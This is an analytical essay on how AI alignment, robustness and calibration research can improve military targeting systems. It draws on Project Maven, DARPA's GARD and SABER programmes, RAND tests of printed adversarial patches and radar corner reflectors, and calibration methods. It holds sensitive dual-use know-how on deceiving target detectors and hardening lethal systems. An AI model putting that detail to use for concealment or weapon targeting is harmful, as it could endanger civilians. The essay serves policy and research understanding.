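# How alignment and reliability research can make weapons systems more effective

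## What alignment and reliability mean, and where they enter a weapons system

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people responsible for them want. Reliability research, which overlaps with it a good deal, is the study of how to keep systems working when conditions change or someone tries to trick them. Most of this work has civilian aims. Researchers want to prevent accidents, and some want to prevent AI systems from slipping out of human control altogether. But armed forces also want machines that do what officers intend and keep working in bad weather, so safety research can have an unintended military benefit, known as spillover. The questions are how large the spillover is for each kind of research, and whether it should change what researchers work on and publish.

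A contract dispute in February 2026 made the question concrete. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use the models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, declined to supply them for fully autonomous weapons, and the reason he put first was technical: today's best systems are "simply not reliable enough". He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, an offer it had not taken up. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* has much the same account of AI companies in general: they think the weapons are not ready yet. If unreliability is the objection, then research that improves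 reliability wears the objection away. (Not all of it in Amodei's case, since he also wanted oversight and guardrails that he said do not exist today.)

### Intent alignment

Intent alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developer or operator wants, whether or not that is good. Here, a system "tries" to do something if training has shaped its outputs towards that end. A system's principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it is built to follow.

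Intent alignment is different from giving a system good values. If a commander wanted to shell a town to terrify its inhabitants, a system with good values would refuse to plan the attack, while a perfectly intent-aligned one would plan it well. The definition of intent alignment allows this, though safety researchers disagree about how much it should trouble them.

The phrase "developer or operator" also leaves open which of the two a model should follow when they disagree. If a company trains a model to refuse a task that its military customer wants done, the model cannot be aligned with both. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz trace the Anthropic dispute to the questions of who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. Better alignment techniques do not settle either question, because both concern who the principal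 is and how far its authority extends.

Military writers already use "alignment" in the intent sense. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne and Bailey, who work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, define it as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement "set by human commanders". Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target. An aligned one respects no-strike zones and ceasefires and does not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. Browne and Bailey make alignment the first of five gates that a military AI system should pass before deployment, and they list reward modelling (training a system against a learned estimate of what people want) among the methods that make the gate practical. Their proposal is not a record of Pentagon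 practice, but it shows two defence authors turning to alignment research as a way to get systems into service. They also note that heavy constraints may make a system less effective.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it. The usual change is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model labels a set of objects "truck" with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are trucks. Interpretability covers methods for finding out how a model reaches its outputs. Instruction-following is a trained tendency to carry out requests as their authors meant them. Runtime assurance uses a simple, checked safety system that takes over when a complex controller is about to break a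 limit.

### The same words in a presidential memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the US military and intelligence agencies. It requires any AI they adopt to have four properties, and it orders research on all four and a revision of weapons policy. Section 6 defines the properties, and its definitions are very close to ideas from machine learning.

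| Property | Meaning in the memorandum | Nearest idea in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | A low failure rate on the kind of input the developers planned for |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions | Staying accurate under distribution shift and deliberate attack |
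| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives | Intent alignment and instruction-following |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed | Human oversight, runtime assurance, methods for interrupting a model |

The definitions of reliability match almost word for word. The US standards institute NIST takes its definition from an international standard, which differs from the memorandum's mainly in adding that the item must perform "for a given time interval". The definitions of robustness are also similar. Future's *7 Techniques for Building Reliable AI Models*, a guide for commercial developers, quotes an international definition under which a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which is stricter than the White House's "variety of circumstances".

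Steerability resembles intent alignment because its definition refers to "given" objectives without requiring that they be good. Intent alignment differs from good values in the same way. Nguyen and Horowitz explain the term as steerable "to the commander's intent". The two concepts aren't identical, since steerability is a power people have over a system and intent alignment is a state of the system, but a better way to make a model pursue its operator's goals would improve both. Section 6 has no entry for calibration or interpretability, though it is hard to see how anyone would monitor a complex model and correct it in time without some of each.

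The shared definitions establish that the military wants what safety researchers are trying to produce, but not that a civilian technique will work in a weapon. That has to be determined separately for each technique, because military and civilian users can define robustness the same way and need very different amounts of it. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's university, says that military use of technology from projects such as self-driving cars would require far more robustness and resistance to interference than civilian designs generally have. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide to British defence policy, likewise ties reliability to remaining effective in "adversarial or degraded environments". A self-driving car has to cope with snow, but not with an enemy who repaints road signs to kill its passengers.

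### The targeting cycle

AI can be used at several points in the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. One example of a target is a mobile missile launcher in a forest.

1. Find. A drone or satellite picks up something that could be a launcher. Image classifiers help here because there is far more material than people can look at. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his forces often left information "on the floor" for lack of analysts.
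2. Fix. Analysts or software establish exactly where the object is and what it is: a launcher, a decoy, or a logging truck.
3. Track. Sensors follow it as it moves, so that the location is still right when a weapon arrives.
4. Decide. A commander judges whether the target is lawful and worth striking, weighs the danger to civilians, and chooses a weapon. (US doctrine calls this step "target", which is confusing.)
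5. Engage. The weapon flies to the target and strikes it, or someone calls it off.
6. Assess. Analysts check what the strike did. If the launcher survived, the cycle starts again.

In US practice, a person has traditionally started each of these actions, but that may be changing. The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that under the doctrine AI could start some steps, with human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

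The more of these steps a machine performs without a person, the more its errors matter. Decision-support software sorts data or recommends actions, while people decide and fire. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every US regional command already uses, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are supervised by an operator who can stop them. Certain ships use these to defend against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

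The last two categories come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. The line between the categories is blurry. Policy, as well as engineering, helps determine where a weapon falls, so the same drone can be semi-autonomous under one set of rules and autonomous under another. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives an example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one at a time, it is unclear whether the brigade or the software selected those targets.

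The directive's main safeguard is as loosely defined as its categories. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". The American phrase has no formal definition, and Tan notes that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. Tan also points out that most of the autonomy may end up outside the weapon, in software that plans operations and proposes courses of action. Such software would count as decision support even if the people approving its proposals had little basis for rejecting them.

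### Three ways to be more effective

The claim that a technique makes a weapons system more effective can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

The most obvious benefit of reliability is fewer errors per engagement. A system that fails to recognise a real launcher misses a target, while one that mistakes a bus for a launcher kills the passengers. A single accuracy figure can hide a rise in one kind of error behind a fall in the other. Browne and Bailey say the acceptability of a 5% error rate in ideal conditions, and perhaps a higher rate in edge cases, depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

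Effectiveness can also mean more engagements per day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The staffing comparison comes from a demonstration, and the Iran figures count targets hit in a campaign where AI was one tool among many. Neither measures accuracy. Reliability plausibly increases the pace because people spend less time double-checking software they trust, which also worries critics. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, some of them warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may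 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Greater reliability can also lead militaries to use a system in situations where nobody trusted it before. Every military has, at least implicitly, a fielding threshold, the failure rate below which it judges a system worth using. A modest improvement that brings a system's failure rate below that threshold can take the system from no use to wide use, so the effect on the battlefield may be much larger than the improvement. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons concerns this kind of effectiveness, and so did his offer of joint research, whatever its motive.

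A technique can help in one of these ways and hurt in another. Software that refers doubtful cases to a person will probably make fewer errors, but it will also process fewer targets in a day.

### Why small improvements multiply

Because the targeting cycle is a chain, modest improvements at each step can add up to a large one overall. Take the five steps up to and including the strike, and suppose that each succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

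0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Raise each step to 98% and the figure becomes 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%. An improvement of eight percentage points per step has become one of 31 points for the chain. Put differently, the attacker goes from about 1.7 attempts per success to about 1.1. Improving a single step does much less: one step at 98% and four at 90% gives 64%. A general method that improves every learned component at once is therefore worth more than a clever fix to one of them, and much safety research aims at general methods.

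The calculation counts completed strikes on intended targets. It doesn't give the rate at which the weapon hits the wrong thing, because many failures, such as losing track of the launcher, end with no strike.

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time could all succeed on as few as 50% of attempts, if no two ever fail on the same attempt, or as many as 90%, if all five always fail together. The product would be exact if testers had measured each step only on cases where the earlier steps had succeeded, but testing components separately doesn't measure them that way.

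In practice, errors often occur together. Fog degrades both the camera that finds the target and the camera that tracks it. A wrong database entry passes from one step to the next, so later results are wrong even if nobody at those steps makes a mistake. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, according to a report at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed degraded communications, software errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. Any of these can affect several steps at once. An intelligent enemy will also look for conditions in which all the steps fail together.

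Suppose each step in a five-step chain succeeds 99% of the time in clear air, which occurs on four days out of five, and 54% of the time in fog, which occurs on the fifth. Each step averages 90%, and the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time, compared with 59% if the steps failed independently. But the chain succeeds on 95% of attempts in clear air and less than 5% in fog, so a commander who knew only the average would greatly overestimate the chance of success on a foggy day.

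Correlated errors do the most damage when a safeguard shares them with the system it checks. If a machine misidentifies 10% of objects and an independent human reviewer misses 10% of its mistakes, 1% of the objects get through with the wrong label. If the reviewer relies on the same faulty database as the machine, he or she may miss every mistake, and up to 10% of the objects get through mislabeled.

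## Robustness training and the recognition of targets

Finding, fixing and tracking a target all depend on recognising it. The best-documented military attempt to automate recognition is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage. A week into combat trials, its first algorithm picked out people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Later figures were lower. In the best-known comparison, reported by Nordot drawing on Bloomberg, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and 30% in snow.

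Those numbers come from press coverage from early 2024, and no newer comparison seems to be public, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. They also omit false alarms, and snow makes tanks harder for people to see too, so the gap in bad weather may be smaller than it looks. But they help explain why the army kept people in the loop. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

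### Why recognition fails in the field

A neural network learns to recognize tanks by whatever separates them from everything else in its training images, which can include the dust around them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A new sensor can also reduce accuracy, because a vehicle looks different at another resolution or through a thermal camera. GZERO Media's introduction to a May 2026 interview with Manson still lists failure in unfamiliar environments among the technology's limits.

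Testing can hide this weakness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they tune the model to do better in the tests, they may make it worse in the tropics without finding out until it is used there.

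An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. Nets and inflatable decoys can fool both people and machines. A newer method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that software computes to disrupt a neural network. To a person, it may look like a meaningless splash of colour. Matt Turek, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2024 that such a patch might make a model miss an object or "misclassify that tank as a school bus" (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

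### Training for change and training for attack

Ordinary training looks for the settings of a model that make its average error as small as possible. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the model's settings, f(x; θ) the model's output, L a measure of error called the loss, and E the average over the training images. The goal is

min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ].

This formula does not account for performance on images unlike those in the training set, so engineers prepare a model for distribution shift by widening the set. They collect images from the new place, or add artificial fog and snow to the ones they have, and then minimise the average error over the larger collection. The method is simple but needs a lot of data. According to Manson's book, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

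Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst case instead of the average one:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as altering every pixel slightly or covering one small square with any pattern. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most harm, while in the outer part the defender chooses settings that keep that harm small. Training alternates between the two.

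1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Software calculates which way to nudge each pixel, nudges it, and repeats.
3. Adjust the model's settings to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the model as it now stands, so that the attacks keep pace with the defence.

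The two kinds of training differ because someone who has studied a model can choose a pattern that exploits its weak spots and that random variation would almost never produce. Training on typical fog helps with future fog because the two are similar, but it doesn't prepare the model for such a pattern. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of preparation in *ARMOR*. They trained a detector, a model that both locates and labels objects, to find cars in aerial footage. Adding artificial weather to the training images raised the detector's average confidence from 0.89 to 0.96 on unobstructed cars, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 on cars carrying a patch designed with knowledge of the detector.

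Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images. The usual explanation is that the model must stop using cues that are informative but easy to alter. Wang and colleagues cite drops of up to 20% for image classifiers, and a 36% drop in average precision for one detector. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.) When Wang's team tried adversarial training on their own small set of images, it was unstable and gave bad results in every condition.

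Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an ordinary model is right 90% of the time on clean images and 10% of the time under attack, while a hardened one scores 80% and 60%. If attackers tamper with a fraction p of the images, the two do equally well when

0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.6p,

which gives p = 1/6. Below about 17% the ordinary model is better. A traffic authority will rarely face that much sabotage, but an army might, so a technique that looks like a poor bargain in civilian life could be a good one in war. The army doesn't get to choose p, though. If the enemy learns that the model is hardened and gives up on patches, the army still loses ten points on every clean image.

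### What GARD built and measured

DARPA's first large effort on the problem was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences against broad categories of attack. Much of the programme's output was material for testing. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and two defence contractors built a virtual testbed called Armory, expanded a library of attacks and defences, and assembled photographs of real printed patches. They also published a collection of defences known to be broken, for others to practise on. DARPA (2021) released all of this publicly, and its programme manager compared the policy to cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them.

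Armory's documentation describes a scenario in which software classifies overhead images in real time while a person monitors it. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for detectors that process overhead views of simulated streets. On 20 images, an adversarial patch cut an undefended detector's average precision from 0.65 to 0.05. The share of real objects it missed rose from 29% to 80%, and the number of nonexistent objects it reported per image rose from about 3 to 56.

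False reports of vehicles deserve as much attention as misses. They waste reviewers' time and, if nobody is reviewing, may draw fire onto whatever is at the reported location. A robust detector would make fewer errors of both kinds, so robustness can make a weapon both more effective and less indiscriminate.

In the test with a weaker patch, the defence in these baselines was worse than no defence, lowering precision from 0.65 to 0.59 on clean images and from 0.43 to 0.40 on attacked ones. Adding a depth sensor helped somewhat, though the stronger patch still cut precision from 0.66 to 0.14. The developers meant these figures as a starting point, so they do not show what GARD's best defences could do. The test also favoured the attacker, who did not have to print a patch and film it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which borrows the set-up of GARD's seventh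 evaluation, notes that GARD pasted the patches into the images digitally.

By March 2024 the programme was winding down, and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to adapt to military needs. Turek said at the same event that DARPA had developed some of the algorithms with researchers at Google and was also giving open-source tools to the wider community. This is a clear example of spillover, since a commercial lab's researchers helped write defences that the military then took over. The transfer is much weaker evidence that any fielded system now recognises targets better.

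### Printed patterns on real vehicles

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes the most detailed military test of printed patches. In the early 2020s the researchers drove a Jeep through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detectors. Digital versions of their patches cut detection almost to zero. Printed versions worked at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate.

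They added that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would expose a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to reconstruct its track. That interval is an average, and because neighbouring frames show the vehicle from nearly the same angle, the detections would probably come in bunches, with longer gaps in which the vehicle might turn off the road.

The team's companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), concluded that adversarial patterns posed no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and attacks of the time. The ARMOR experiments of August 2026 make that conclusion harder to maintain. Wang and colleagues put a printed patch on a car roof and filmed it with an aerial camera overlooking a side street. The average confidence of their undefended detector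 fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The two results are compatible, probably because the street camera captured the pattern clearly. A patch is a much greater threat to a low drone or a fixed camera than to a distant aircraft.

ARMOR is a defence that avoids full adversarial training. It blacks out the background in some training images and puts random patterns on the cars, so that the model learns to rely on the car and ignore anything stuck to it. The table compares ARMOR with a detector given only ordinary training plus artificial weather. The figures are average confidence that a car is present, and a detector usually reports an object when confidence exceeds 0.50.

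| Condition | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch, made without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch, made to beat the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a car roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The defence brings a real gain with little loss of performance on clean images, except under motion blur, where the drop is 0.30. A moving drone produces plenty of blur, so that drop would matter more to an air force than to a traffic department. The defence is also not secure, since the most effective of several variations on the digital attack lowered confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

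The low confidence scores overstate the damage in one respect. Under the patch made to beat it, the ordinary detector had a confidence of only 0.14 but an average precision of 0.95. It gave the cars low scores but still ranked them above nearly everything else in the picture. How much a patch hides therefore depends partly on the confidence threshold the user sets, and 63 test images of a single street aren't enough to establish how that would work elsewhere.

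Other recent work suggests that defences work less well on images unlike those they were trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two leading patch defences on driving scenes, after both had done well on their training images. One often failed to find the patch or blacked out buildings by mistake. The other's average precision fell by half, and by 80% on a stricter version of the measure. Winter, Martini and colleagues say in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026) that defences for detectors lag behind those for classifiers, and that researchers have no standard way to compare them. This is a serious gap for military users, who have to find a vehicle in a landscape before they can identify it.

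### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds up a detailed image from many radar pulses sent along a flight path. It works at night and through vegetation, but the images are hard for people to read, so armed forces have a strong reason to automate their interpretation. Zhang and colleagues note that academic networks correctly classify more than 99% of the images in MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of military vehicles. But every MSTAR image shows one of ten vehicle types, already centred and cropped. The RAND team also trained a detector on an existing data set that places the MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, where it had to find the vehicles as well as identify them. Its average precision was 57%. Average precision and classification accuracy are different measures, but much of the difficulty is evidently in finding the vehicles.

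They then simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up on radar as bright spots. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, but those placed on the vehicles cut precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on images with reflectors brought precision back to 56%.

The recovery is impressive but narrow. The retrained model faced the same type of reflector in the same central position, so it had learned to handle one known attack. In terms of the min-max formula, the researchers fixed δ in advance instead of letting an attacker choose a new one. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a scene completely. The whole experiment took place on a computer, so the results are at best suggestive of how airborne radars would perform.

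### Planning for a thinking adversary

GARD's successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is a 24-month DARPA programme to attack the military's own AI systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much research has addressed natural distribution shift, but adversarial attacks have not been demonstrated in operational settings, and the risks remain "largely unknown". In laboratory studies, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the researchers usually control the data and can see inside the model, which is a reason to distrust the findings.

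The plan has two exercises, which the programme's manager set out in Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In one, attackers try to slow a ground vehicle that drives itself across country. In the other, they try to make an autonomous drone fail at a reconnaissance or strike mission. They may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells them to consider effects on several sensors, since the vehicle carries cameras and lidar and the drone may carry a thermal camera. The score is

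R = 1 / (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights w add up to one. If all three start at 1 with equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed raises R from 1 to 1.2, a 20% improvement, which is what DARPA expects by the third of four experiments. R measures how good the attackers are. A high score would expose weaknesses without showing that anyone can fix them.

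*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May, with field tests to come. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

The drone exercise also shows how robustness can lead to autonomy. According to Bastian, engineers are adding AI to the drone so that it can finish its mission after jamming cuts off human control. The drone must then rely on its own perception. The better that perception resists deception, the more sense it makes to let the drone continue its mission, which may be a strike.

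In June 2026 the agency published a broader research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, for university teams working on security problems that companies neglect. It defines adversarial robustness as keeping up intended performance under deliberate attack from "a thinking adversary", and its authors argue that attacks have moved well beyond subtle changes to data. They set five challenges:

- keeping models sound when someone has poisoned part of the training data;
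- defending systems against opponents, including other AIs, that probe them repeatedly and adapt;
- keeping a group of AI agents working when an enemy has subverted some of them;
- protecting models that go on learning in the field;
- measuring robustness well enough to support decisions about certification and deployment.

The fourth challenge combines two problems that training formulas treat separately. A model that learns from the data it receives in a new country must adapt to the new terrain while rejecting false data that an enemy has planted. The real and false data may look alike, and because DARPA holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, researchers must find a way to tell them apart. None of the five challenges is specifically about recognising objects in images. The agenda's examples come mostly from large general-purpose models and agents, so even if the agenda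 succeeds, its direct effect on target recognition may be modest.

### Does civilian research carry over?

The classic academic attack changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, which makes it a poor model of battlefield deception. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise into a remote sensor, and that one who has already broken into the computer network can do more destructive things there. Training against tiny changes therefore gives little protection against camouflage nets or paint. Decoys fit the training formula even less well, because it assumes that the correct label stays the same while the image changes. An inflatable tank has a different correct label from a real one, and a model will learn to tell them apart only if the training data or another sensor shows some difference between them.

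Research on adversarial patches is much closer to military use. The attacker in ARMOR is a driver who wants to keep an aerial camera from detecting his car, and a tank crew wants much the same. The paper's stated uses are civilian, such as traffic monitoring, but military users face the same constraints: few labelled images, changing weather and limited capacity to run a large model on a drone. The method improved results on drone footage of a car park and with a much smaller detector, though the researchers retrained it each time. Training methods may transfer to new settings better than already trained defences do, but the evidence for this is one paper about cars in ordinary video. There is less public evidence for thermal cameras and radar, and success in visible light is only a weak reason to expect success with them.

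Publishing attacks helps both sides, but people who want to hide benefit first because they can practise on public models. In the ARMOR experiments, a patch made for an undefended detector cut the retrained detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. Secrecy gave a classifier little protection in a RAND test on small photographs. Attackers who knew nothing about the classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 18%, and attackers who knew everything reduced it to 8%.

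The side searching for targets can catch up, as the radar retraining showed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers need days to weeks to develop a fix, then hours to update the software. The time needed to notice the deception varies widely and depends partly on luck, because the detector gives no error message when it misses a vehicle. A crew hiding under a patch can't easily tell whether it is working either. Open attack research probably favours the searcher in the long run, provided that the searcher checks its results often and can retrain quickly. A rich military with its own engineers can do this more easily than an army that bought its detector from abroad.

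## Calibrated uncertainty and the decision to strike or ask

A detector that mistakes a bus for a launcher does less harm if it gives the label low confidence, because software can then send the image to a person instead of passing it on as a target. This works only if the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network attaches to each label, reflects the chance that the label is right. Ordinary training does not ensure that it does.

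The common measure of how far a model falls short of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Testers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

The sum runs over all M bins. |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have a confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are correct, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

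*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but nobody can tell from its scores which images to check.

Guo's team found that the large networks of the time were overconfident, typically by 4 to 10 percentage points. Once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, training continues to lower the loss by raising the network's confidence scores.

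### The Air Force missile test

The standard military example of bad calibration is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first did well on data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence still implied a success rate of 90%.

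The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change hurt performance most. Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles that way. Armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint and hardly any from others. Some researchers fill the gap with artificial images.

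All of this rests on remarks by one official, Simpson, who did not say how many images the test used or how the program's confidence was measured. Later accounts have also embellished the story. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the 25% figure came from "real conditions", whereas Defense One described a test of an experimental program.

Taken at face value, though, these figures imply an ECE of at least 65 points, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. An officer who believed the scores would have expected about 100 mistakes in 1,000 detections but would have gotten about 750. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, and he was probably right, since an officer can allow for a program's 25% accuracy if its confidence scores are also 25%.

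### Methods for correcting and using confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

1. Set aside some labelled images that the model did not train on.
2. Divide all the raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If T is greater than 1, the highest confidence falls and the others rise.
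3. Choose the T whose results best fit the correct labels of those images.
4. Use the same T for every new image.

Dividing by T never changes which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays exactly the same. In one of Guo's tests, on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, this single number cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. (The US Office of Naval Research supported the researchers, but so did the Gates Foundation, so the funding is weak evidence of any military plan.)

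Temperature scaling probably would not have prevented the missile program's failure. If the program was right about 90% of the time on oblique images, its scores were already correct there, and developers fitting T to those images would have left it near 1. Temperature scaling assumes that new images resemble the ones used to choose T. Ovadia and colleagues tested it on images altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. It worked under mild distortion, but the calibration error grew substantially as the distortion did. Ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, held up better under strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but running them takes roughly five times the computing, a serious burden on a small drone.

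Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a list of plausible ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a basic version.

1. Run the model on about 500 labelled images it has never seen.
2. Score each image as one minus the model's confidence in the correct label, so that bad mistakes get high scores.
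3. Find a cutoff that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. With 500 images it is the 451st lowest score, slightly above 90% to allow for the limited sample.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

The list then contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model produces long lists. An officer might act on a list containing only "launcher" and send one containing "launcher, logging truck, bus" to an analyst. But the 90% is an average over all images, and the basic method tends to do worse than that on difficult kinds of images. New images must also come from the same distribution as the 500, so the guarantee would no longer hold after a switch to overhead missiles.

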